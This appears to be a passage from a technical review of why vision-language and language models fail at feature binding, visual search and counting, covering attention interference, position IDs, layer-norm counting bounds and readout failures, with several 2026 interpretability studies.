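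Unlike the usual CLIP, theirs let each word take in information from the words on both sides. A version that used only the words to the left scored 68.3 on GenEval, 2.1 points lower, though it matched images with captions equally well. This fits the idea that vectors for individual words matter to a generator in ways that contrastive training does not measure. The left-to-right version still beat T5, so this change cannot explain why the two studies disagree about CLIP. Other differences could, including the generator's architecture, the amount of training data and the prompts, which are short in GenEval and more complex in the test that Wang and colleagues used.

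In both studies, a language model worked well as the encoder, and the results depended on which layer was used. Chen and colleagues got 73.0 on GenEval by combining a middle layer with one about three quarters of the way through the model, compared with 72.6 for the last layer and 68.1 for an early one. Their gain over the last layer was much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found.

The studies provide less evidence about binding itself, because a GenEval average can rise when a model counts better or places objects more accurately, and an attribute score includes prompts with only one object. Other factors can also matter as much as the encoder. Larger images and two rounds of fine-tuning raised the GenEval score of Chen and colleagues' largest model, which uses CLIP and a language model together, from 71.1 to 82.9. That 11.8-point gain is larger than the 7.3-point gap between their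 best and worst encoders. Wang and colleagues note that guidance strength, which controls how closely the generator follows the prompt, can affect the score more than the choice of encoder.

An encoder that has also learned from images is not necessarily better for this purpose. Chen and colleagues compared a text-only language model with a multimodal one, and the text-only model scored higher on GenEval (72.6 to 70.0) but slightly lower on T2I-CompBench. Generators that use a VLM as their text encoder, such as Qwen-Image-2.0, may do so for other reasons, like accepting images in the prompt.

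## Why vision-language models confuse objects that share features

A good image encoder's patch tokens contain most of the information about which colour goes with which shape. The language model in a VLM still has to look up the right patches among hundreds, and that lookup becomes unreliable when several objects share features. VLMs can therefore easily find the only green object among many objects but still fail to find the only green L among green Ts and red Ls.

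### Searching for one feature and for two

Campbell and colleagues adapted Treisman and Gelade's search experiment for GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Each image had 4 to 50 distractors, and half the images also had a target. In the easy condition, the target was a green circle among red circles. In the hard condition, it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so every distractor shared either the target's colour or its shape. The researchers also tested versions with spheres and cubes, and used 1,000 images for each combination of condition and style.

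All four models were perfect in the easy condition, even with 50 distractors. In the hard condition they were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects, and their accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects grew. Crowding alone therefore cannot explain the errors. Accuracy fell even though the prompt told the models to describe each shape before answering, which gave them the chance to go through the objects one at a time.

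In a second test, Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, meaning sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. When the models listed the objects in scenes of 8 to 15 shapes, they made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets. Image generators showed the same pattern when drawing such scenes.

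In a puzzle that required comparing three pairs of shapes, GPT-4V named all the features correctly 85 per cent of the time when the pairs were in one image. Giving each pair its own image raised this to 100 per cent.

### How shared features blur a lookup

Attention gives some weight to objects that only partly match a query, and their combined share grows with their number. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements from a model. Suppose a query for a red square scores each object by how many of the two features it has, and each match adds 3 to the score. The target scores 6. Red circles and blue squares score 3. With $N$ such distractors, the target's attention weight is

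$$\alpha_{\text{target}}=\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+N e^{3}}=\frac{1}{1+N e^{-3}}$$

The target's weight is 0.80 with 5 distractors that partly match it, and 0.29 with 50. If the 50 distractors share nothing with the target, they score 0 and the target's weight is 0.89. Each partial match gets far less weight than the target, but 50 of them together get more weight than it does.

The lookup returns a weighted average, so the model also has to determine from that average whether a red square was there. Suppose half of the 50 distractors are red circles and half are blue squares. With the target present, red objects contribute 64 per cent of the average, and so do squares. With the target absent, each contributes 50 per cent. With only four distractors, the figures are 92 per cent when the target is present and 50 per cent when it is absent. The evidence for the target therefore weakens as distractors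 are added, and the average contains both "red" and "square" even when there is no red square.

Searching for a single feature avoids this problem. If the query is "green" and all the distractors are red, the average contains no green unless the target is present. Any trace of green therefore shows that the target is there, even if the target's weight in the average is small.

In the search for two features, stronger matches can offset the crowding. With $N$ distractors, each match has to add $\ln(4N)$ to the score to keep the target's weight at 0.80. That is 3.0 for 5 distractors and 5.3 for 50, so this tenfold increase in distractors takes less than twice the match strength.

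### Evidence that the codes overlap

The example assumes that a red square and a red circle have partly the same representation. Haputhanthri and colleagues' similarity analysis of Qwen2.5-VL-7B supports this, because it favoured a compositional code over a conjunctive one. They combined four colours with four letters to make 16 objects, showed each object alone at 81 positions, and averaged the vectors of the patches that contained it.

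A purely compositional code would also produce Qwen's correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, so that correlation is not evidence of a partly conjunctive code. If two objects that share one feature have a similarity of one half, the ideal compositional pattern for these 16 objects correlates at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. LLaVA-1.5-7B correlated at 0.83 with the compositional pattern and 0.56 with the conjunctive one, and Gemma 3 12B at 0.62 and 0.46. By the same reasoning, compositional structure alone would give conjunctive correlations of 0.52 and 0.39, so any conjunctive component would be small.

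Haputhanthri and colleagues then measured where Qwen2.5-VL's attention went in scenes with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. Among the distractors, attention went mainly to those that shared a feature with the target, as the example predicts. This measurement alone does not show that the misplaced attention caused wrong answers.

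Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, connected overlap to errors more directly. They computed a "concept vector" for each of 36 colour-shape combinations in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. To get each one, they averaged the vision encoder's output vectors over many images of that object alone, subtracted the average for all objects, and scaled the result to length one. The similarity between two concept vectors depended mainly on whether the objects shared a feature and hardly on which feature it was. Pairs that shared a colour, pairs that shared a shape and pairs that shared nothing formed separate groups.

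To check that the models use these vectors, the researchers replaced one with another. If $\hat v_A$ and $\hat v_B$ are the concept vectors for red and blue, they changed every image token $h$ to

$$h' = h-(h\cdot \hat v_A)\,\hat v_A+(h\cdot \hat v_A)\,\hat v_B$$

which removes the red part of the token and adds an equally strong blue part. On photographs, this made the models report the new colour between 85 and 96 per cent of the time. One image of a red rose produced a fluent description of a blue one.

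Directions taken from trained probes were much less effective, changing the reported colour only 3.7 per cent of the time in Qwen and Gemma, although the probes recognised colours almost perfectly. The probes therefore detected colour in a way the models do not use. Shapes in photographs were also harder to change, with success rates of 26 per cent at best, possibly because a round pool has little in common with a drawn circle.

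The researchers then ran a search task with up to 40 distractors. For each image, they found the distractor whose concept vector was most similar to the target's, then grouped the images by that similarity. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 in the three models when the target was present, and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. Similar distractors made the models miss targets and report ones that were absent.

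The evidence is weaker than these correlations make it look. Averaging over groups of images removes much of the scatter. Similarity also depends mostly on whether two objects share a feature, so the result partly repeats the finding that shared features make search harder.

A colour-matching test is more informative because it shows whether the geometry predicts anything that the features alone do not. The models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and had to choose the one closest to a target colour. Savietto and colleagues measured how far the chosen colour stood out in concept-vector similarity and in hue, then compared how well each measure predicted the model's confidence in its choice. Concept-vector similarity correlated with confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, and hue at 0.60 to 0.66. Both measures predicted the choice about equally well, in roughly 70 per cent of cases. The model's geometry is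 therefore more useful for predicting when the model will be unsure than which colour it will choose.

### The cost of separating similar things

Overlap between vectors is also useful, which complicates the obvious remedy of moving them apart. Savietto and colleagues computed vectors for 100 hues and found that nearby hues had similar vectors, especially among the hues that people call green. This similarity lets a model apply what it has learned about "red" to both crimson and scarlet, but it also makes those shades harder to tell apart. As hues grew more different, the similarity fell to a minimum and then rose again for some very different hues, so even unrelated colours can interfere slightly. The pattern was almost the same in all three models.

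*Bound by semanticity* (2025) formalises the trade-off that Frankland and colleagues described. It considers a system that treats items as similar when they lie within a certain range of each other. The system generalises best when that range covers about half of the space of possible items. A wider range makes individual items harder to identify, while a narrower one keeps them distinct but misses real similarities. The researchers also trained an image network to recognise birds, and it showed the same tension between naming the species and reflecting how closely species are related.

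### Search in newer models

The newest models make far fewer errors in this kind of search. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked six model configurations whether a red T was present among red Ls and black Ts. On the largest displays, which had 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50 per cent and o4-mini 54 per cent, about chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90 per cent without extended reasoning and 98 per cent with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent. Every model scored 100 per cent when colour alone identified the target.

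This weakens the idea that a model with a compositional code must examine objects one by one. GPT-5.5 seemed to work that way, since its reasoning grew by about five tokens for each additional letter when the target was present. Claude Opus 4.8 was right almost every time with a median of only about five tokens in total. Wick suggests that it judged the task too easy to need deliberation. The attention example shows how a model could succeed without deliberating, since modestly sharper matching is enough to find one target among a few dozen distractors. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Opus works this way.

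Wick also tested whether the letters were too small to read. Blurring them had little effect on how much GPT-5.5 reasoned until the image was badly degraded, so the extra reasoning came mostly from the search.

In the human data that Wick used for comparison, each extra item added 26 milliseconds when the target was absent and 9 when it was present. Treisman and Gelade had also found a larger increase for absent targets. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern in the coloured search, using 2.9 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 5.0 when it was present. In a search for a black T among black Ls, however, it used 12.5 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, so the reversal seems to depend on the task.

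*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,250 people with three small Google models on the same images, which contained up to 256 objects each. The models had an error rate below 5 per cent when the target, a yellow square, had a unique colour. In the harder searches for a combination of features, their error rate reached 40 to 50 per cent. Across the 18 types of search, the models' error rates correlated at 0.82 with people's error rates and at 0.91 with people's response times.

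One result does not fit simple interference. In one search for a yellow square, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares, each of which shared one feature with the target. In another, a third of the distractors were blue circles, which shared neither. In the attention example, this change would raise the target's weight with 127 distractors from 0.14 to 0.19, so the search should become easier. It did for people, who could ignore everything blue and check only the yellow objects, but the models did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of distractors and to the models' inability to filter the display first and then check what remains.

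The kind of error also varied in ways that interference alone does not predict. In the mixture with blue circles, the models tended to answer that the target was present. In the hardest three-dimensional search, they missed up to 79 per cent of targets but were almost always right when there was no target. If the evidence for a target differs only slightly between displays with and without one, as in the worked example, small differences in how much evidence a model needs before answering "present" could produce either pattern.

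A model that always gives the same answer in a search test scores 50 per cent when half of the images have a target. Wick found that GPT-4o almost never reported a target when there was none, so its score of 50 per cent with 32 letters means that it missed nearly every target. According to *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025), weaker models often default to "false", which inflates their accuracy on images without a target.

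Search can also fail when no binding is needed. Zhang and colleagues' models missed about half of the plain yellow squares among 255 speckled yellow squares. Claude Opus 4.8 was at chance when it had to confirm that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted one.

### How a model finds an object by its position

To find where in the model binding goes wrong, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced how Qwen2-VL-7B matches features to objects. They gave it an image of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, such as "a red square, a blue circle and a". The model had to complete the caption with the remaining object, perhaps "green triangle".

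The model solves this task with position IDs, which refer to objects by their place in the image and play the role that binding IDs play in text. An expanded version of the study, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three groups of attention heads that act in sequence.

| Heads | Layers in Qwen2-VL | Function |
|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | 12–16 | At the words "red square", find the matching patches and bring back that object's position ID |
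| ID selection | 18–19 | At the last token, work out the position ID of the object still to be described |
| Feature retrieval | 20–27 | Use that ID to find the object's patches and fetch its colour and shape |

The activations at the last token cluster by the missing object's position in layer 19, regardless of its colour and shape, and by its colour and shape in layer 27, regardless of its position.

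The researchers confirmed what the heads do by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose an image has an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the caption has already mentioned the orange one, so the correct next word is "purple". They also ran the model on an image with the triangles swapped and copied the output of the ID selection heads from that run into the first. The purple triangle is on the left in the swapped image, so the copied ID points left. In the original image, the orange triangle is on the left, and the model became more likely to answer "orange". The heads' output had specified a location, which the later layers used to fetch whatever was there.

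A more direct test changed the image tokens themselves. In the 2025 version, Assouel and colleagues showed four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one. They estimated the difference between the position IDs of places $A$ and $B$ by averaging, over many images, the difference between the attention keys of the patches there. Adding this difference to the keys of the object at $A$, and subtracting it from the keys of the object at $B$, should swap the two objects' IDs:

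$$K'_A=K_A+D_{A\to B},\qquad K'_B=K_B-D_{A\to B}$$

The model then gave the colour of the wrong object, as predicted, in 93 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of places. The researchers got this result by changing the layers that contain the feature retrieval heads. Changing only the earlier layers, or all layers at once, had much less effect.

The 2026 version found the same three groups of heads in seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. The tests used realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals. With the best edit strength and number of heads for each model and group, editing the position IDs redirected the answer more than 79 per cent of the time in every case. In the Qwen models, an ID mainly records an object's place relative to the other objects rather than its absolute place in the image. This was less clear in the LLaVA models.

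The models also reuse the IDs in other tasks. Assouel and colleagues improved the models' accuracy on questions such as which colour was directly left of a given object by adding IDs taken from the caption task. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also needed these heads to list and count objects. Disabling the 250 most important of its 2,560 heads reduced its counting accuracy to zero, while disabling the 500 least important left it near 70 per cent.

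### What happens to the IDs when features repeat

Assouel and colleagues compared two kinds of grid, one whose objects shared many features and one whose objects shared few. For a four-by-four grid of the first kind, they used every combination of four colours and four shapes, so each object shared its colour with three others and its shape with another three. For the second kind, they chose 16 combinations from nine colours and nine shapes, repeating colours and shapes as little as possible.

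Position IDs were weaker in grids whose objects shared features, both at the words describing objects in the caption and at the last token, where the model selects the missing object. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on four-by-four grids was 0.79 with distinct objects and 0.59 with shared features.

The researchers then tried to repair the IDs. For each position, they averaged the last token's activation in layer 18 over the grids with distinct objects. When the model processed a grid with shared features, they inserted the average for the missing object's position. Accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.70, recovering about half of the loss. On three-by-three grids, it rose from 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for distinct objects.

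The 2026 version repeated the repair in four other models, replacing only the output of the ID selection heads. The results varied.

| Model | Distinct objects (%) | Shared features (%) | Shared features, repaired (%) | Part of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 31% |
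| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 11% |

Half is therefore close to the best case. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained least, perhaps because its IDs were imprecise even with distinct objects, and the repair relied on those IDs.

The repair is good evidence that weak IDs cause some binding errors. However, it supplies the ID of the correct position, which in effect gives the model the object's location. The gain shows that the object's features were still in the image tokens and that the model could retrieve them once it had a clear location, but not how the location became unclear.

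The rest of the loss could have several causes. An average taken from other images may be a poor substitute for a precise ID. The feature retrieval heads may also mix in features from neighbouring objects after they receive the right ID. Repairing the selection step would not correct that error.

The 2025 version leaves open why the IDs degrade when objects share features. The 2026 version attributes this to interference during ID retrieval, when the model has to match a description such as "red square" against patches that may also contain red circles and blue squares. On the crowded four-by-four grid, the worked example of this kind of lookup gives the correct object a weight of 0.76, so about a quarter of the retrieved position would come from other objects. The model has to do this for 15 descriptions before it can identify the one missing object, so small errors could add up.

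That explanation fits the weaker IDs at the caption's words, but the evidence for it is correlational. A stronger test would sharpen the attention of the ID retrieval heads alone and measure whether the later IDs and the answers improve. It is also unclear why Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses 39 points when objects share features, while the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B loses only 22.

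## How transformers count, and why the right count may not be spoken

To answer a counting question, a model has to find the items that match, tell them apart, add them up, and turn the total into a number word. Crowded images make the first two steps harder. But models also miscount even a few clearly separate items in text, so something must also go wrong in adding them up or in naming the total. Researchers disagree about which.

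### From an average to a total

Attention cannot simply add up items, because its weights always sum to one. If a token attends equally to three copies of the word "cat", it receives the average of three nearly identical vectors. Thirty copies give almost the same average, so the count is lost.

A network can avoid this by also attending to something that does not grow with the number of cats, such as a marker at the end of the text. Suppose that, before the weights are scaled to sum to one, each cat has weight 1 and the marker has weight $\gamma$. With $n$ cats, their share of the output is

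$$\lambda_n=\frac{n}{n+\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 10$, three cats make up 23 per cent of the output and thirty make up 75 per cent. The share now depends on the number of cats, but later parts of the network have to convert a proportion into a total. Each additional cat also raises the share by less than the one before. The second adds 7.6 percentage points, and the twenty-first adds only 1.1.

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, calculated the cost of this conversion for a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text of up to $L$ characters. In the simplest version, the readout multiplies the share by $\gamma$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Before rounding, the estimate is too low by

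$$n-\frac{\gamma n}{n+\gamma}=\frac{n^2}{n+\gamma}$$

Rounding gives the right answer for every count up to $L$ only if this error stays below one half, which requires $\gamma > 2L^2-L$. For $L = 100$, $\gamma$ must exceed 19,900. A hundred spaces then make up 0.5 per cent of the output, and the readout has to magnify that share about 20,000 times. Shaffy and colleagues prove that no choice of parameters avoids the problem, because with this kind of readout the largest vector in the layer must grow in proportion to $L$. Attention that does not scale its weights to sum to one can count exactly with parameters of a fixed size.

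Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard length. This can make counting easier, even though it discards information about size. When the layer normalises after attention and then applies a learned scale, the required parameters grow only as $L^{3/4}$. The normalised vector moves along an arc instead of a straight segment, and the arc distorts small counts less. If the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the marker, ordinary attention divides by a total that is 10 per cent larger, while normalisation divides by a length only 0.5 per cent larger.

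Normalising before attention without a learned scale limits how large $\gamma$ can become, which sets a maximum count that increasing the other parameters cannot raise. That maximum grows roughly as $e^{\sqrt d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, so it matters for very small networks but not for one with 4,096-dimensional vectors.

Language models use a different readout, which has one vector for each possible output token and chooses the token with the highest score. Shaffy and colleagues show that such a readout can count with parameters of a fixed size, because it only has to tell neighbouring counts apart, not recover the distances between them. But the margin between the highest score and the next shrinks as the text gets longer. In networks they trained, the smallest margin fell from about 0.001 for texts of up to 100 characters to about 0.000001 for texts of up to 1,000,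 so a little noise is enough to make the model pick a neighbouring number.

*When can transformers count to n?* (Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) had already found related limits. According to Shaffy and colleagues, one of its methods needs vectors long enough to represent every word in the vocabulary separately. Another uses attention followed by a feed-forward network, whose output must change more and more steeply as the counting range grows. Transformers of a fixed size can therefore count only up to some limit.

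These theorems describe what parameters could do, which may differ from what training finds. Shaffy and colleagues' results also cover only one attention layer. They offer these results as a hypothesis about larger models, and report that high counts are also closer together than low ones in the activations of Qwen3-4B.

### How a language model tracks the length of a line

Language models count well in at least one task where counting helps them predict their training data. Source code, old emails and scanned documents often have lines of limited width, so a model must sometimes predict a line break as the next token. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

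In one example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including the space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens instead of characters, but it has learned how long each token is. Attention heads in the first layers combine these lengths into a running total of characters since the last line break.

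The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a curve that twists through about six dimensions. If they lay along a straight line, either the vectors for high counts would have to be very long, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish. The curve keeps all the vectors at a similar length and still separates neighbouring counts.

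In the first layer, each attention head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only in the sum of these outputs. Heads in the second layer sharpen the estimate, but a probe trained on the result was still typically off by about five characters.

Attention heads estimate how much room is left by comparing the current character count with the width of the previous line. A head's query and key matrices rotate the curve of counts relative to the curve of widths, so that a count of 45 matches a width slightly above 45. This raises the similarity between matching vectors from about 0.25 to nearly 1, and the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. One head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. In later layers, the remaining space and the length of the next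 word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the account by replacing the activation for one count with the average activation for another, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. When they removed the six-dimensional part of the activations, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, and called them "visual illusions".

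The study shows that a transformer can accumulate a useful total over many tokens in a single pass. But Claude only has to use that total to choose between a word and a line break, not state it.

### Readout failure in text

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) argues that language models usually have the right count but fail to turn it into a number word. The test questions had answers from 1 to 9 and asked, for example, how many cats a short passage mentions. Restricted to those nine digits, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 13.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. A linear probe on an early layer's activation at the last token gave the right count 98.7 per cent of the time.

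Garcia found that the activations encode the count along a direction almost perpendicular to the vectors the readout uses to score number tokens. The similarity was at most 0.032 in any layer, about what a random direction would give. Garcia attributes this to ordinary text, where digits mostly appear in dates, lists and similar contexts, so training rarely aligns their vectors with a count. Extra training on counting questions roughly tripled the similarity and raised accuracy from about 25 to 51.5 per cent, while extra training on sums such as 3 + 4 = 7 left the similarity almost unchanged.

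Garcia then retrained only the nine stored vectors for the digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the model had to choose a digit.

| Task | Original model | Probe | Retrained digit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in a passage | 13.7 | 98.7 | 60.7 |
| Characters | 49.3 | 96.8 | 98.0 |
| Length of a list | 57.7 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Addition | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When the model could write any token, the repair's accuracy at counting items in a passage was 0 per cent. One reason is that the digits' vectors are shorter than those of most other tokens, so spaces, line breaks and punctuation get higher scores. Retraining part of the attention layers worked much better, reaching 83.1 per cent accuracy in free text on a mixture of counting and addition tasks.

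That second repair weakens the idea that the model fails because the count points in the wrong direction. The model now answered correctly, even though the count's direction in the early layer was still just as unrelated to the digit vectors. Later layers can transform a vector before the readout, so an early activation does not have to resemble the output. Garcia accepts that part of the failure lies in how attention carries the count to the answer.

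How badly the model miscounts also depends on the prompt. In free text, the original model's accuracy in counting items in a passage ranged from 0.1 to 38.8 per cent across Garcia's test formats. In another test, with passages of up to 20,000 tokens and up to 20 items, the same model averaged 45 per cent when it did not write out its reasoning.

Garcia's probes may also read a count that the model does not use. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that a probe could read the running count from the last token of the prompt at every depth tested, in every model. But changing the activation along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. In the models that did respond to interventions, the count built up across the tokens of the items and reached the last token only later. A readable count at the last token is therefore weak evidence that only the final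 step is broken.

### Counting with written reasoning

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the total itself is often imprecise when a model answers immediately. They hid between 1 and 20 short records, such as a city's score in an audit, in long passages of essays and asked how many there were. They tested each of 12 models or pairs of models with and without written reasoning. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy without reasoning was 100 per cent for three records, 30 per cent for ten and zero for twenty. Reasoning raised each model's average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

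When the model answers without reasoning, some attention heads at the last token attend to most of the records at once. Disabling these heads in Qwen3-8B changed its count by an average of 54.5 per cent of the true number, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed it by 4 per cent. So the model collects information from all the records, but that information is imprecise.

The researchers looked at the activation at the end of each record, which should encode how many records have appeared so far. A regression probe explained 91 per cent of the variation in this number, but a classifier predicting the exact number was right only 46 per cent of the time. In other studies too, a probe that tracks a count closely can still be off by one much of the time.

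The activations that the models use to answer became harder to tell apart as the number of records grew. In Qwen3-8B, the distance between the average activations for neighbouring counts fell to 6 per cent of its value at one or two records by the time the count reached about eight or nine. In Google's Gemma-4-E4B, it fell to 11 per cent. The theory of averaging predicts this shrinkage, but these models have many layers and could have lost precision in other ways.

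When the model reasons in writing, it lists the records one by one. Before each new item, certain heads focus on the next record. In one example with ten records, about 90 per cent of the attention one head paid to records went to the next one. The model then takes the answer from its list. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 97 per cent when the researchers erased the records in the prompt but kept the finished list, and fell to 1 per cent when they erased the list instead.

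Shan and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B keeps track of its place in an unnumbered list by copying the activations for one record into the position of the record before it. In 24 of 30 trials, the model then skipped a record and continued from the later place. It did so in none when they copied in the original activations. This does not prove that the model has an internal counter that goes up by one at each step, because the copied activations also contain the record itself. A model that looked for whatever followed the last city on its list would skip ahead in the same way.

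The researchers also measured how well a classifier could read the final count from the activation just before the answer. The table gives its accuracy in per cent for counts from 1 to 10. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Model | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers trained from scratch | 24 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 99 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 58 | 70 |

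The largest gap comes from transformers with only four layers, in a measurement where the reasoning model had a correct list to read from. Early in training, the final count could already be read perfectly after a correct list, but the model's own answers were right only 12 per cent of the time because it could not yet write such a list. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the list, which gives the model an exact record to add up.

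Writing a list also creates more chances to fail. If each lookup succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a list of twenty items is complete only 82 per cent of the time. Shan and colleagues used this kind of calculation to explain why reasoning helps less in long texts, where each lookup is harder. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B averaged 98 per cent on passages of up to 20,000 tokens, but 73 per cent when the average included passages of up to 100,000.

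### Counting letters

Counting letters poses a difficulty that counting cats or city records does not. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two vectors for ten letters. To count the letter r, it must have learned that "straw" contains one and "berry" contains two. The difficulty arises in finding the items, because the letters have no vectors of their own for attention to pick out.

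Tokens make letters harder to find, but models can still learn some facts about what their tokens contain. To track line length, Claude had to learn how many characters each token has. In Garcia's character-counting task, a probe recovered the right number from the model's activations almost 97 per cent of the time, although the model itself chose the right digit only about half the time.

Tokens also cannot explain every error. Shan and colleagues trained small transformers to count how often three chosen characters appeared in a window of 256, with a separate token for each character. The network that answered immediately was right only 21 per cent of the time, while the one that first wrote out each matching character was right 95 per cent of the time. Spelling a word out before counting should therefore help both by giving every letter its own token and by letting the model deal with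 the letters one at a time.

### Readout failure in vision-language models

VLMs have a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, studied four small VLMs, two from InternVL2 and two from Qwen3-VL. They used four sets of artificial images with one to nine separate objects, plus a set of real images. For each model, they trained one probe to predict the true number of objects, another to predict the model's answer and a third to predict whether that answer was wrong.

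Most types of probe recovered the true number well, with average scores above 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The probes for the true number peaked in earlier layers than the probes for the model's answer. The two sets of probes also relied on different directions in the activations, especially when they were nonlinear. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the right count but base their answers on something else.

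They tested this with an intervention on the smallest model, InternVL2-1B. If $y$ is the true count, $\hat y$ is the model's answer, and $w_y$ and $w_{\hat y}$ are the probe's directions for those two numbers, they changed the last token's activation $x$ to

$$\tilde x = x+\alpha\, r(x)\,\frac{w_y-w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y-w_{\hat y}\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and $r(x)$ scales it to the size of the activation. On images with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 per cent. Random directions did not help and were harmful when strong. So the probe's directions do influence the answer. But the researchers had to know the true count to choose the direction. The experiment shows that they could push the model towards the right number, not that the model already had it.

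The practical method does not require the true count. When the error probe predicts a mistake, the system shows the model its first answer, tells it that the answer is definitely wrong and asks again. On the artificial images, this improved accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points. The largest gain was 15.6 points, from 34.6 to 50.2 per cent, for InternVL2-4B on images with varied colours and shapes.

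In that case, asking again about every image did slightly better than the selective method, with 50.9 per cent. It was better in seven of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and equally good in one. The error probe was most useful for InternVL2-1B, which often got worse when the researchers questioned all its answers.

The average gain of 5.3 points does not show that the models held the right count internally, because guessing at random after an error is detected could add as much. The models were wrong on about 46 per cent of the artificial images. A perfect error probe, followed by a random choice among the other eight numbers, would correct one error in eight and add about 5.7 points. The 15.6-point gain is better evidence, since random guessing could have added only about 8 points there.

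The error probe may also have learned which images are hard. If a model usually fails on images with eight or nine objects, a probe that detects large numbers can predict errors without detecting any conflict between the model's answer and a correct internal count. Comparing errors and correct answers on images with the same number of objects would separate these explanations.

### Where the studies disagree

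Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, tested the stages separately, calling them individuation, magnitude awareness and symbolic mapping (connecting an amount to its number word). They trained a small VLM from scratch to count black stones on a Go board, with white stones as distractors. Its training covered counts up to 99 for characters in text but only up to 49 for stones in images. It counted perfectly within both ranges, but its accuracy was zero from 50 stones on.

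To find out whether the model had lost track of the stones, the researchers trained a probe on each of the image's 361 tokens to detect a black stone, then added up the results:

$$N_H=\sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector for one position on the board, and $f$ is 1 if the probe detects a black stone there and 0 if not. This "hidden number" matched the true number even at 120 stones. Within the trained range, hiding one to five stones from the model lowered its answer by exactly that many, so the model uses these tokens.

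Pang and colleagues then asked the model whether an image and a text contained the same number of items. For 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet it could not name any of those numbers, and often answered 49, a small number such as 5 or 6, or nothing at all. In about three quarters of cases, the most important attention heads for counting in images and in text did not overlap. The researchers conclude that the model represents number separately for images and text, and fails to connect an unfamiliar visual amount to the right word.

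That conclusion places the failure at the same stage as El-Shangiti and colleagues do, but the evidence doesn't cover the step before it. The researchers calculated the hidden number themselves by adding up values, so it shows that the model found the stones and kept them apart, but not that it added them up. A model that failed to add them up would have the same correct hidden number and give the same wrong answer. The comparison task helps, since it requires some information about the total, but a rough estimate could be enough to beat guessing. El-Shangiti and colleagues and Garcia read the total from a single vector, which is better evidence that the model adds, but only for numbers up to nine.

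Neither explanation of readout failure accounts for the other study's results. Pang and colleagues repeated their tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, which counted small numbers of characters in text perfectly but often failed to count stones. The model could produce the right digits, so poorly aligned digit vectors cannot explain its errors with images. A break between vision and language cannot explain why Garcia's models miscounted cats in a text passage. One difference is that Pang and colleagues let the model reason in writing, whereas Garcia mostly tested immediate answers. Shan and colleagues found that written reasoning alone raised Qwen3-8B's average from 45 to 97 per cent.

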